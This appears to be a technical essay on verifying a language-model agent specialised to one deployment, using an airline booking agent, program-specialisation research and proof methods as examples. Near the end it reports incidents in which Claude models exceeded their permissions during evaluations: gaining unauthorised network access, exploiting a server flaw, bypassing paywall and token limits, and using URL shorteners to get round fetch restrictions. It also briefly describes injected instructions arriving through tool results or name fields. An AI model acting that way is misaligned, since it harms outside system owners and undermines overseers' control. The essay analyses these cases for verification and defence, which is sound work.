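# Specialising a general AI agent to one deployment so that it can be verified

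## What is to be verified, and why a general agent resists it

An AI agent is a language model, or some other program that makes decisions, together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and keep records up to date. One underlying model can do all of these jobs, and the instructions and tools that the operator supplies determine which one it does. Verifying a system means establishing that it always, or never, behaves in some stated way. This is hard for an agent that accepts almost any instruction, because the verifier has an enormous range of situations to cover. Specialisation is a proposed solution. An engineer takes everything known in advance about one use of the agent, derives a narrower system from it, and verifies that system instead. Compiler researchers have long treated ordinary programs in a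 similar way, using a technique called partial evaluation, which computes in advance whatever depends only on inputs already known.

### Agents, policies and properties

An agent's policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Let h be the history so far, including the instructions, every message, and every tool call with its result. The policy is a function π that returns an action a = π(h). Most language models draw their words at random, in which case π(a | h) is instead the probability of each possible action. The surrounding software carries out the action, adds the outcome to h and runs the policy again. A company's rules for its staff are also called policy, so "written policy" is a clearer term for those.

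The deployment context is everything known about one use of an agent before it runs: the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which precede every conversation), the tools, the permissions, the users and the operating domain (the stated conditions under which the system should work). A fixed input has a value that the operator knows before deployment and cannot change without a new check. An open input, such as a customer's message, a retrieved page or a tool result, arrives during use.

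A property is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Each run of an agent leaves a trace, the sequence of its messages and tool calls, and a property divides traces into permitted and forbidden ones. The agent has the property if every trace it can produce is permitted. If the agent's policy samples, the traces it can produce include every trace with a probability above zero, so a "never" property is hard to satisfy. A model that gives some small probability to every token (a word or word fragment in its vocabulary) can in principle emit any tool call.

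### An agent that changes and cancels bookings

A convenient example is the airline agent from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Its rules are harder than those for the benchmark's retail shop because many depend on both membership tier and cabin class. *τ²-Bench* (2025), its successor, prints the full written policy. The agent can look up a customer and look up, change or cancel a booking; *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools in all, including one that hands the customer to a human. A refund follows from a cancellation and goes back to the original payment method within five to seven business days. An airline could equally give refunds their own tool. At each turn the agent either sends a message or makes one tool call. The policy states, under both flight changes and cancellations, that the booking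 system does not check the rules, so a forbidden cancellation goes through if the model sends it.

Two of the rules can serve as test cases. The agent must list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before it updates the booking database. It also may not modify flights booked in basic economy, one of three cabin classes.

Neither rule is yet a property. The confirmation rule lists five kinds of update in brackets but omits cancellation, which also updates the database. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the airline's rules into logical conditions that deny tool calls. Its version requires confirmation for every tool that alters a reservation, but accepts a confirmation given anywhere in the conversation and for any reservation. A customer who has agreed to an extra suitcase has then, formally, also confirmed the cancellation of a different trip.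 The condition is exact and a program can check it, but it is much weaker than what the airline presumably wants.

The basic-economy rule has a different gap. Every reservation, including basic economy, may change cabin, but *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that the policy does not say whether a customer may upgrade to economy and then change the flight, or whether the customer may cancel and rebook. The paper catalogued fifteen such loopholes in the airline's written policy. Three models released in 2025 each had four attempts at every airline task. On two tasks that depend on upgrading first and changing the flight afterwards, the models together succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts at one and 6 of 12 at the other, judged against the benchmark's single accepted answer. A later revision of the benchmark permitted the manoeuvre in one task and refused it in the other. Verification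 cannot resolve this kind of disagreement, so somebody has to decide what the rule is.

The following versions are precise enough to work with:

- **Confirmation property:** every call that changes or cancels a booking comes after a message listing the details of that action and a reply in which the customer agrees to it.
- **Basic-economy property:** no call changes the flights of a booking whose cabin class, at the moment of the call, is basic economy.

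The second permits the upgrade-then-change route. An airline that wants to block this route can forbid flight changes on any booking that was ever in basic economy. That rule is just as precise, but a checker must know the booking's past to apply it. Researchers have written such rules in several notations. *NOMOS* (2026) attaches the basic-economy sentence to the flight-change tool as a single condition on the cabin. *Soteria* (2026) writes formulas over the order of calls, requiring every cancellation to come after a lookup of the same reservation and a check that none of its flights has flown.

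### What a check can deliver

A proof shows that a property holds for every input in a stated set, either by deduction or by checking every case. It applies to the system as the verifier described it, so if the description of a tool is wrong, the deployed agent can violate the property even though the proof is valid.

A statistical bound is weaker. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives one for a component that scores tool calls and blocks the suspicious ones. Suppose a conversation has at most H steps and the operator will tolerate a fraction δ of unsafe conversations. The designer calibrates the blocking threshold on a set of known violations so that the chance of letting a violation through is at most δ/H at each step. Summed over H steps, the expected rate of unsafe conversations is at most δ. With 20 steps and a tolerance of one conversation in a hundred, the component may miss at most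 one violation in 2,000. The bound holds for any shape of distribution, provided that the cases in deployment and the calibration cases are alike enough to have come from the same pool. A customer who studies the component and words a request to slip past it breaks that assumption. The bound is also an average over the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn, so the rate can exceed δ with an unlucky set.

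Passing a set of tests shows only how a system behaved on those tests. In Cao's runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 60% of the airline tasks, which consisted of 50 scripted conversations with four attempts at each. On one of them, GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in three and Mistral Large 3 in two. So when a model samples its outputs, a single pass doesn't show that it will pass again on the same input. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a safety claim has to establish what a system cannot be made to do, and that for this purpose the 0.1% of failures behind a score of 99.9% are more informative than the score. Tests are still the easiest way to find a violation, and they can supply the data for a statistical bound if the tester draws enough conversations from the right population.

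### Rice's theorem

A proof is the most desirable of these results, but a theorem from Rice (1953), *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, appears to rule it out. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, correctly and in finite time for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property. The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited memory.

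Suppose a checker could decide, for every possible agent, whether it satisfies the confirmation property. For any program x, we could build an airline agent that ignores its customer, runs x and, if x halts, cancels a booking without asking. This agent violates the confirmation property exactly if x halts, so the checker could decide whether any program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so no such checker can exist. The same argument works with any other non-trivial behaviour in place of the cancellation.

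The theorem rules out only a method that works for arbitrary programs. Rice noted in the same paper that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and engineers rely on such methods daily. The theorem also does not apply to a checker that may return "unknown", and tools of this kind have proved termination, the property in Turing's result, for industrial code such as device drivers. Developers can also write programs in a restricted form that makes proof easy. Nor does the theorem apply to questions about how a system is put together, such as whether the software gives the model access to the cancellation tool. An engineer can answer that question by reading a configuration file. If the model has no access, and no other tool has the same effect, the agent will not cancel anything, whatever its customers write.

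### Does it help if the system must halt?

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment using a judge, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether the judge would approve all of its outputs. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven guarantees, starting with a guarantee that the system halts, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models. A feed-forward neural network always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a verifier could run the judge on the model's output for each one. An agent runs the model in a loop that may never end, so it lacks this guarantee unless a counter stops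 the loop after a set number of rounds. Melo and colleagues argue that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but concede that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

Halting alone does not make a property decidable. Rice had already shown that his result still holds when only functions defined for every argument are allowed. It also holds for the primitive recursive functions, roughly the programs in which every loop has a limit computed before it starts. A small variation on the earlier agent shows why. Suppose the agent takes a number n from its customer, runs x for n steps and, if x has finished by then, cancels a booking without asking. This agent halts for every n, but deciding whether it ever violates the confirmation property means deciding whether x halts. The property is decidable for the neural network because the network halts and the length of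 its input is limited to L.

An operator can easily give a deployed agent both limits by capping the length of messages and the number of steps. The airline agent is therefore technically decidable, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from verifying it. But the caps alone don't prevent mistakes, since an agent that halts on its twentieth step can still cancel the wrong booking on its second.

Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding option: run the judge on each output during use and replace whatever it rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee then depends on the judge and the mechanism that applies it, rather than on the model. To check the confirmation property, the judge would need the history as well as the proposed call.

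### Does the certificate survive a change?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a bound on size helps only with one fixed system. Gumbau Mezquita grants that such a system, if finite, is decidable by exhaustive search. But a guarantee across all finite configurations is undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, and a general system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. The paper then models change as a computable rule Φ that takes a program to its next version. For a suitable Φ and a property P, no procedure can decide for every program whether the update will preserve its status with respect to P. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the behavioural property "keeps its status under Φ". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can keep its certificate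 only if it has stopped changing what it computes.

One condition of the theorem is that a program that never produces any output must lack P. The two airline properties do not meet this condition, because an agent that does nothing cancels nothing and so has both. The condition also undermines the conclusion about certificates. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, P is "answers every input" and Φ is an update after which the program answers only the input 0, so every program that had P loses it. A checker given that P holds today can therefore always correctly predict its loss.

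The conclusion does follow if the silent program is safe and stays safe after the update. For example, suppose an agent runs an arbitrary program x and then cancels a booking with the customer's consent, and an update removes the request for consent. Before the update, the agent is safe whatever x does, but afterwards it is safe only if x never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every x. The repaired argument therefore applies to the kind of property an airline cares about.

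The argument is still about arbitrary programs, and the word "only" makes its conclusion too strong. An agent whose vendor rewrites its greeting every week computes a different function every week, but it may keep the basic-economy property throughout for a reason anyone can inspect, such as the flight-change tool rejecting basic-economy bookings. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem need not apply where the permitted changes come from a small fixed set. Many deployed agents do not rewrite themselves. Their weights change only when the vendor ships a new version, and any notes they save are more input, part of h. For these agents the practical consequence is modest. A certificate covers one version, so the next version needs its own check before it begins work.

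### Decidable and still out of reach

Even with size bounded and the version frozen, verification can require a great deal of computation, as results about the transformer, the network design behind current language models, show. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given transformer encoder accept. This is undecidable for commonly studied classes of encoder, but becomes decidable once the input has a maximum length or the arithmetic a fixed width, as it has on real hardware. For fixed precision, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) show in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that deciding whether a transformer accepts anything, or whether two transformers are equivalent, is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. For ordinary neural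 networks with a fixed number of inputs, the usual verification problem is NP-complete, according to *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026). That is also hard, but solvers can handle enough instances to sustain a yearly competition.

Translating the model into something simpler has the same problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) reduces a transformer of the kind used in language models to a weighted automaton, a much better understood machine. The method needs a matrix whose size grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power 2θ, where θ is a truncation parameter. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and θ = 5, that is 10⁵⁰.

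Describing a system in a decidable theory does not guarantee that verifying it is practical, either. Gumbau Mezquita contrasts general systems with narrow ones that can be described in the theory of real closed fields, the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, and infers that certifying the narrow ones is tractable. Alfred Tarski proved that theory decidable, but the standard decision method, eliminating the quantifiers from a formula, can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ already exceeds 10³⁰⁰ at n = 10. The theory also cannot express the exponential function, which transformers normally use in every layer to weigh one token against another.

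With 100,000 possible tokens, a 1,000-token customer message to the airline agent has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues suggest that exhaustive checking remains tractable up to about 2⁸⁰ cases, roughly 10²⁴. The number of possible messages exceeds that limit once a message is five tokens long. Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages are gibberish, but a proof over all inputs must cover them because a customer can send them.

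Fixing the deployment context does not shrink this number. The system prompt and the list of tools are now known, but the customer can still write anything. Verification therefore gets easier only for properties that depend on very little of what the customer writes. The basic-economy property is one. Whether a flight-change call violates it depends on the booking's cabin class, which has three values, and on whether the call alters the flights. That makes six cases, one of which is forbidden, and the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages matter only through the call they lead to. The confirmation property is harder to check, because some component must read the customer's reply, which could be any message, and judge whether the customer has agreed to this particular action. Two rules on the same page of the policy can therefore need quite different kinds of check, so the question for a specialised agent is which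 property becomes checkable, over which inputs, once the context is fixed.

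## Separating fixed inputs from open ones: lessons from program specialisation

Many programs take one input that rarely changes, such as a configuration file, and another that is new on every run. Compiler researchers studied how to separate the two decades before language-model agents existed. Researchers later found that a program specialised to the rarely changing input is often easier to verify. Their results give some idea of what an operator gains by fixing an agent's context.

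### Partial evaluation

Let P be a program with two inputs, s and d. The user knows s in advance and learns d only when the program runs. (The letters stand for "static" and "dynamic", the compiler literature's words for fixed and open.) A partial evaluator, or specialiser, takes P and a value of s and produces a residual program Pₛ such that

Pₛ(d) = P(s, d) for every d.

"For every d" means that the residual program must behave as P would, even on inputs that nobody has thought of, including malformed and hostile ones.

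The usual first example is a program that raises x to the power n:

power(n, x) = 1 if n = 0, and x · power(n − 1, x) otherwise.

Suppose that n is fixed at 3. The specialiser carries out every step in the definition that depends only on n. It can evaluate the test "is n zero?" each time, because n takes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. It cannot carry out the multiplications, because x is unknown, so it writes them into the residual program. The steps are power(3, x) = x · power(2, x) = x · x · power(1, x) = x · x · x · power(0, x), and the last factor is 1. The residual program is power₃(x) = x · x · x, which contains no test or recursion.

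If the user instead fixes x at 2 and leaves n open, the program stays almost as it was. The specialiser can write 2 wherever x stood, but the recursion depends on n, so the residual program still calls itself an unknown number of times. Both choices fix one of the two inputs, but only fixing n removes the recursion. A specialiser that tried to write out the calls for every n would never finish, so practical specialisers need a rule for when to stop.

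Language models show the same thing on a larger scale. In the transformers behind most current models, the internal values computed for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A server can therefore compute the values for the system prompt once, store them and reuse them in every conversation. Vendors sell this as prompt caching. It is partial evaluation in the strict sense because, apart from rounding, the model with stored values assigns the same probabilities to every reply as the model that reads the whole text afresh. Caching saves much computation, but it hardly helps a verifier, because the customer's message still passes through every layer and all of the weights. How much simpler the agent becomes depends on how much of its computation relied on the fixed inputs alone, so the number of inputs an operator has fixed is a poor guide.

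### Specialising an interpreter

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Int(p, d) takes the text of a program p and some data d, and returns whatever p would return on d. If we fix p and specialise the interpreter to it, we get

Intₚ(d) = Int(p, d) = p(d) for every d.

The residual program Intₚ does what p does, but it is written in the interpreter's implementation language. The specialiser has therefore compiled p from one language into another. Yoshihiko Futamura described this in 1971, and it is now known as the first Futamura projection. The second projection specialises the specialiser to a particular interpreter, which is possible because the specialiser is itself a program with two inputs, an interpreter and a program for it to run. The result is a compiler that takes any p and returns its translation. The third projection specialises the specialiser to itself, which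 gives a program that turns interpreters into compilers. The verification work below needs only the first projection.

For example, in a very small language, a program could be a list of instructions, each either "add one" or "double", which the interpreter applies in order to a whole number d. The interpreter needs a loop to go through the list and a test to tell the two instructions apart. Specialising it to the list "add one, double" produces 2(d + 1), which contains neither the loop nor the test.

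An agent looks a lot like an interpreter, with the system prompt as the program p and the customer's messages as the input data d. On this view, holding the airline's prompt fixed should yield a compiled booking agent, a residual program that handles only bookings.

### From an interpreter to a proof

There is good evidence that specialisation helps with verifying ordinary programs. *Verification of Programs by Combining Iterated Specialization with Interpolation* (De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2014) describes a method built on VeriMAP, a verifier for programs in a C-like language. The method starts from an interpreter for that language written as Horn clauses, which are logical rules of the form "A holds if B and C hold". Some clauses describe what each kind of command does to the variables, and others list the commands of the program being verified. The rest define a statement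 called "unsafe", which holds if some run leads from an initial state to an error state. The program is safe exactly when "unsafe" does not follow from the clauses.

VeriMAP first specialises the interpreter to the C program. This is the first Futamura projection, and it leaves clauses about this program that no longer mention the commands of the language. VeriMAP then specialises these clauses to the initial state, meaning whatever is known about the variables at the start, and passes the result to a solver called FTCLP. If the solver finds no answer in time, VeriMAP reverses the clauses so that the search runs backwards from the error states, specialises them again and calls the solver again. Every step preserves whether "unsafe" follows from the clauses.

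The paper's introductory example has a loop and two variables, which start at x = 1 and y = 0. Each iteration replaces x by x + y and y by y + 1, so the pair (x, y) runs through (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 3), (7, 4) and so on. The loop may stop after any number of iterations, and x must then be at least as large as y. The program and the starting values are fixed, and the number of iterations is open.

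A proof for any number of turns needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each turn preserves. On its own, FTCLP finds the candidate x ≥ y, but a turn does not always preserve it, because x = y = 0 meets the condition and the next pair is (0, 1). The program never reaches x = y = 0, but the solver has no fact that excludes this state, so it keeps unrolling the loop for ever. Specialising to the initial state supplies the missing fact. VeriMAP unrolls the loop twice and then generalises by widening, which drops bounds that change from one turn to the next and keeps those that don't. Here it keeps x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0. Since x is at least 1, the next value of x, which is x + y, is at least 1 + y, the next value of y, so each turn preserves x ≥ y and the proof holds for any number of turns.

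De Angelis and colleagues tested the method on 216 problems, 179 safe and 37 unsafe. The programs ranged from a dozen to about 500 lines, and each problem had a two-minute limit. The team compared two ways for the specialiser to generalise, that is, to replace exact facts with weaker ones so that specialisation ends. The simpler way uses only widening and keeps one general version of each predicate. The finer way also computes convex hulls and can keep several versions.

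| Method | Answered | Out of time | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTCLP alone | 116 | 95 | 5 |
| VeriMAP, simpler generalisation | 128 | 88 | 0 |
| VeriMAP, simpler generalisation, with FTCLP | 160 | 54 | 2 |
| VeriMAP, finer generalisation | 178 | 38 | 0 |
| VeriMAP, finer generalisation, with FTCLP | 182 | 34 | 0 |

Adding specialisation to the solver raised the share of problems answered from 54% to 74% or 84%, depending on how the specialiser generalised. The average time per answer, counting time lost on failures, fell from 107 seconds to 61 or 36 seconds. With the finer generalisation, VeriMAP without the solver already answered 178 problems, so most of the improvement came from specialising well. The comparison may understate or overstate the value of specialisation as a whole. In the worked example, the first specialisation has already removed the interpreter from the clauses that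 FTCLP alone starts with. If this was also true in the benchmark, the table measures only what the later specialisations add.

Of the 182 answers in the last row, 136 came in the first pass, which starts from the initial state. The other 46 needed at least one reversal, which brings in the error states. The property is therefore also a useful fixed input. Someone checking only the airline agent's basic-economy property can discard everything that does not affect flight changes.

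Thirty-four problems remained unsolved, although none of the programs was large. No algorithm can settle every set of constrained Horn clauses. *Analysis and Transformation of Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification* (De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2021) therefore includes "unknown" among the three possible answers of an automatic solver that always stops.

The proof also depends on the interpreter. The clauses in the example treat x and y as unlimited whole numbers. On a machine with 32-bit integers, x exceeds the largest possible value on the 65,537th turn and typically wraps round to a negative number, so the assertion fails. The interpreter and the specialiser are both part of the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. In a proof about the agent, the description of what the airline's tools do would also be part of the trusted base.

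### Proofs that a reader can check by searching the text

Supercompilation, a kind of specialisation due to Valentin Turchin, can produce a residual program whose safety is obvious from its text. A supercompiler runs a program on inputs that are partly unknown. When the next step depends on something unknown, it branches to follow each possibility. If it reaches the same state again, it links back to the earlier one, creating a loop in the residual program. If a new state only resembles an earlier one, it may replace both with a more general state so that the process ends.

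The test cases come from hardware. Processors that share memory keep private copies of parts of it in caches, and a cache coherence protocol stops them from working with conflicting copies. One such protocol, Synapse N+1, puts each cache in one of three states: invalid, valid or dirty (holding a change that main memory does not have yet). The model tracks only the number of caches in each state. All caches start out invalid, there can be any positive number of them, and five kinds of event change the counts. After a read miss, for example, one invalid cache obtains a valid copy and every dirty cache becomes invalid. The protocol is the fixed input, while the number of caches and the sequence of events are open. There can be any number of caches and the sequence can be any length, so it is impossible to test every case.

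The model includes a test that returns "False" if the caches reach a forbidden state. If "False" does not occur in the residual program, no number of caches or sequence of events can lead to a forbidden state. A leftover "False" does not prove the protocol unsafe, because it may sit on a branch that no input reaches. Lisitsa (2005) verified a series of protocols this way. Verifying the IEEE Futurebus+ protocol took around 3 seconds, while another researcher had reported around 3 minutes with a different method in 2000. Lisitsa calls the timings very rough, and five years of hardware improvements must account for some of the difference.

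In those proofs, the supercompiler worked on the protocol models directly. In *Verification of Programs via Intermediate Interpretation*, Lisitsa and Nemytykh (2017) put an interpreter between the supercompiler and the protocol models. The proofs still succeeded for the same family of protocols, including MSI, MESI, MOESI, DEC Firefly, Xerox PARC Dragon and Futurebus+, although some models needed a second round of supercompilation. They also succeeded with an interpreter for a different language, a small imperative one called WHILE. The 3-second timing applies only to the direct proofs.

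The paper's central theorem helps explain why the interpreter disappears. Much of the interpreter's work is matching patterns in the program text against data. The text is fixed, so each pattern is a known constant, and each step of the matching leaves a shorter pattern. Under the conditions of the theorem, the supercompiler never has to treat two stages of the same match as one, so it can continue until it reaches unknown data. In the Synapse model, the first such data is the list of events.

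Other researchers had already verified these protocols, and Lisitsa and Nemytykh suggest that their models may serve better as a challenge for program transformation than as a way of verifying protocols. They also describe the complexity of the processes involved as huge. Both lines of work concern programs of modest size in languages with an exact definition, whereas an agent's system prompt is written in English.

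### Removing what a configuration does not need

Debloating is a more practical relative of partial evaluation. A debloating tool deletes code that a particular use of a program does not need, in the hope of making the program faster and giving attackers less to exploit. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) tested ten tools on twenty programs. Only 13% of the attempts produced a sound and robust program.

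One source of trouble is that many tools use sample inputs, rather than a known s, to decide what code to keep. The tool runs the program on inputs the user supplies and removes the code that did not run. *Reducing Software's Attack Surface with Code Debloating*, a dissertation from Georgia Tech, calls the result the "over-debloating problem", in which the remaining program supports only the given inputs. It points out that if this were acceptable, a table mapping each sample input to its output would do just as well. In the notation above, a tool that relies on samples guarantees Pₛ(d) = P(s, d) only for each d in the sample. Among the tools in the comparative evaluation, the compiler-based specialisers are closest to partial evaluation.

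An airline would make the same mistake if it trimmed its agent to the parts used in one month of conversations. Suppose the airline cancelled none of its own flights that month. The rule that lets a customer cancel after the airline has cancelled the flight would go unused, and the trimmed agent would refuse people who are entitled to a refund. Past conversations are a sample of the open input, so an operator can safely remove something only if the fixed inputs alone show that no customer can ever need it.

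### What fixing an input changes

The property φ(o) holds when output o is acceptable. Before specialisation the claim is "for every d, φ(P(s, d))", and afterwards it is "for every d, φ(Pₛ(d))". The two programs give the same output for every d, so the claims are either both true or both false. Specialisation therefore cannot make an unsafe agent safe. In the experiment by De Angelis and colleagues, each of the 216 programs was as safe in the last row of the table as in the first, and only the number of answers changed.

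Choosing a value for s, by contrast, drops the claim about all other values. In the program with x and y, the assertion does not hold for every starting value, because if both variables start at 0, a single turn gives x = 0 and y = 1 and the assertion fails. It does hold when the program starts with x = 1 and y = 0. A verifier would therefore be right to reject the general program, but that result does not matter to someone who always starts from 1 and 0. Similarly, a general agent with a cancellation tool will violate the confirmation property under a prompt that tells it to cancel without asking. The airline does not use that prompt, so it does not need a proof that covers it.

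Fixing the context leaves a weaker claim to prove, which may be true where the general one was false, but this gain lasts only while the context stays the same. Specialising can also give the analyser a simpler object, and how much simpler depends on what the specialiser could compute in advance. Sometimes the result is no simpler. With n = 1,000, the power program becomes a thousand multiplications in a row, which is longer than the original. Fixing a language model's system prompt leaves the cached model about as complicated as before.

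### When the open input is itself a program

The fixed and open parts can also be swapped in the small language of "add one" and "double". If d is fixed at 5 and the list of instructions is open, the residual program still needs its loop and its test. It is still an interpreter, but it always starts from 5.

Fixing the program does not always help either. In a richer language, one can write a program u that treats its input as another program and runs it. For any program q and data e,

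Intᵤ(q, e) = q(e).

The operator has fixed the program, as the first Futamura projection requires, but the result is another interpreter. A claim about Intᵤ for every open input is a claim about every program, so Rice's theorem applies in full. In practice, capping the length of q helps no more than capping the length of a customer's message.

A system prompt that amounts to "help users with whatever they ask" is close to u. The airline's prompt is more like an ordinary booking program, because it lists what the agent may do and tells it to refuse everything else. But a language model reads the system prompt, the customer's messages and the tool results as one sequence of tokens, with the same weights, and nothing in the computation ensures that only the prompt can give instructions. Vendors train their models to give priority to the operator, and that generally works. However, the model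 learned this tendency from examples, and a verifier would have to prove that it holds before using it as a premise in a proof. Text that arrives through tools raises the same problem, since a tool that reads online content can also bring in hostile instructions, as Willison (2026) notes. Conventional software has a similar weakness when it pastes a user's text into a database command. Programmers fix this by passing the text separately, as data that the database never executes, but a language model has no equivalent separation.

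The comparison with u holds in that the residual agent keeps the model's whole ability to follow text. An analyser cannot discard the parts of the model that deal with, say, poetry or Python, because a customer may write in either. But the comparison exaggerates, because a customer's message does not control a model in the way that a program controls an interpreter, and nobody has shown that every behaviour can be produced by some message.

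In another respect, the comparison overstates how fully the prompt determines the agent's behaviour. An interpreter follows p exactly, so p determines what Intₚ does, but a model follows its prompt only approximately. The written policy also has gaps, such as the loopholes Cao catalogued. The agent can therefore cancel a booking without consent even when the customer is not attempting an attack.

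An interpreter does give its verifier one advantage, which is that it can perform only the operations its author supplied. The small language has two, adding one and doubling, and neither makes a non-negative whole number smaller. A program of any length therefore cannot return a number smaller than the one it started with. The proof depends only on the two operations, so it covers every program even though the program is completely open.

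An agent's tools are its operations. If the code of the flight-change tool rejects every booking in basic economy, and no other tool changes flights, the basic-economy property holds whatever the customer writes and however the model responds. The confirmation property is harder to guarantee this way because no database field records whether a customer has agreed. Fixing a tool generally helps a proof more than fixing a prompt does. Another approach is to replace the interpreter with an ordinary program, as researchers do when they compile an agent into code that no longer calls a model at every step.

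### An inventory for the airline agent

Before using any of this, an operator has to know which inputs are fixed. Many inputs fall between fixed and open because they normally change, but the operator could take a specific step to hold them constant. These are marked "fixable" in the table.

| Input | Status | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fixable | Use a dated version or host the weights |
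| Sampling | Fixable | Fix the settings and random seed, or cover every draw in the proof |
| System prompt | Fixed, apart from slots such as the date | Give each slot a type and a range |
| Tool schemas | Fixed | Keep them under version control with the prompt |
| Tool implementations | Fixable | Require a new check before each release of the booking system |
| Memory between conversations | Fixable | Switch it off |
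| Database | Open contents, fixed structure | Return typed fields and little free text |
| Live web | Open, but fixable here | Block the connection and test the block |
| Customer messages | Open | Cap their length |

The model version can change even when the operator's configuration file does not. A vendor may sell access under a general name and later put new weights behind it, which changes the policy. Sampling can also vary when the temperature is set to zero. This setting makes a model choose the most probable token each time, but servers process requests in batches, and small rounding differences between batches can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. It is safer to count the random draws as part of d and to require the property to hold for all of them.

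The system prompt in *τ²-Bench* includes the current date and time, which the benchmark holds constant but a real airline cannot. Under the written policy, a customer may cancel any booking made within the last 24 hours, so the same request can be permitted in the morning and forbidden in the afternoon. The verifier has to treat the prompt as constant text with a slot for the date and time, and the proof must hold for every value that might fill it.

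A tool's schema is easy to confuse with its implementation. The schema gives the tool's name and the types of its arguments, and it is all the model sees of the tool. The implementation is the code that runs when the model calls the tool, often in a booking system that the airline updates for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose an update makes the cancellation tool cancel one passenger's seat instead of the whole reservation. The schema may not change, but a proof that relied on the old behaviour no longer applies.

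The database's fields should be classified separately, because some are more open than others. A verifier can check all three cabin classes, but not every possible passenger name, because names are free text. The agent can update passenger information at a customer's request, so a customer could store a sentence in a name field, and the agent would read it back as a tool result in a later conversation. Memory, if the operator leaves it on, can also carry a customer's text into later conversations. In both cases, the text would then look like the airline's own data. Limiting the length and characters of names restricts what a customer can store in them, but does not fully prevent this.

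### When a fixed input turns out to be open

An entry in the inventory is a statement about the world and can be false. Two reports from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how this happens.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment had left the connection open. The evaluators had treated the lack of internet access as a fixed input, so a valid proof that assumed a closed network would not have applied to the system they were running. Anthropic writes that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When it reviewed its own recent evaluations, it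 found further misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

The false statement in the prompt may have made things worse. In Anthropic's preliminary view, it could have led the models to doubt whether the systems they found were real. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. Such an instruction still makes sense to the model if the operator's description of the network is wrong.

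In the second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some of the limits were in the tools and on the websites. The report groups the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal, and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

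These cases weaken the kind of proof that looks only at an agent's operations, because it needs a complete list of them and no such list exists for a tool that reaches the live web. A URL shortener gives a page a second address, so restricting the addresses in the agent's calls may not restrict the pages that come back. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case in which Claude requested a token and used it to query a dashboard of public vote counts, data that normally costs a fee. The dashboard's query function was not on any list of the agent's tools, but web access had in effect added it, along with every form and server flaw within reach.

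*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by removing the input, cutting live web access in all of its internal tests. That is a significant loss for a laboratory that wants to know how its models behave online. The airline would lose nothing, because changing and cancelling bookings requires only the booking system. The airline should still try to open an outside connection from within the agent's environment before each release, because a failed attempt is stronger evidence that access is blocked than a line in a configuration file.

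## Replacing the agent with a fixed program or workflow

Even after an airline has fixed every input it can, it still runs a language model that reads whatever the customer types and chooses the next tool call. The strongest reduction is to have the model write an ordinary program once, before deployment, and then run that program instead of the agent. Programs have an exact meaning, so the verification methods that work for small C programs and cache protocols can then be used. A milder reduction keeps some model calls but fixes the order in which steps can run.

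### Compiling the agent into code

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the stronger kind for office work such as insurance approvals. A user lists the steps and rules of a job in a structured text file. The system picks a template, which is tested code for a common type of job such as processing records in batches, and adds ready-made modules for things like database access. It combines all of this with standing constraints, such as privacy rules, in one prompt. The model writes only the business logic, typically a function of 20 to 50 lines, which the system inserts into the template. The model has no opportunity to invent a database connection because the template already contains one.

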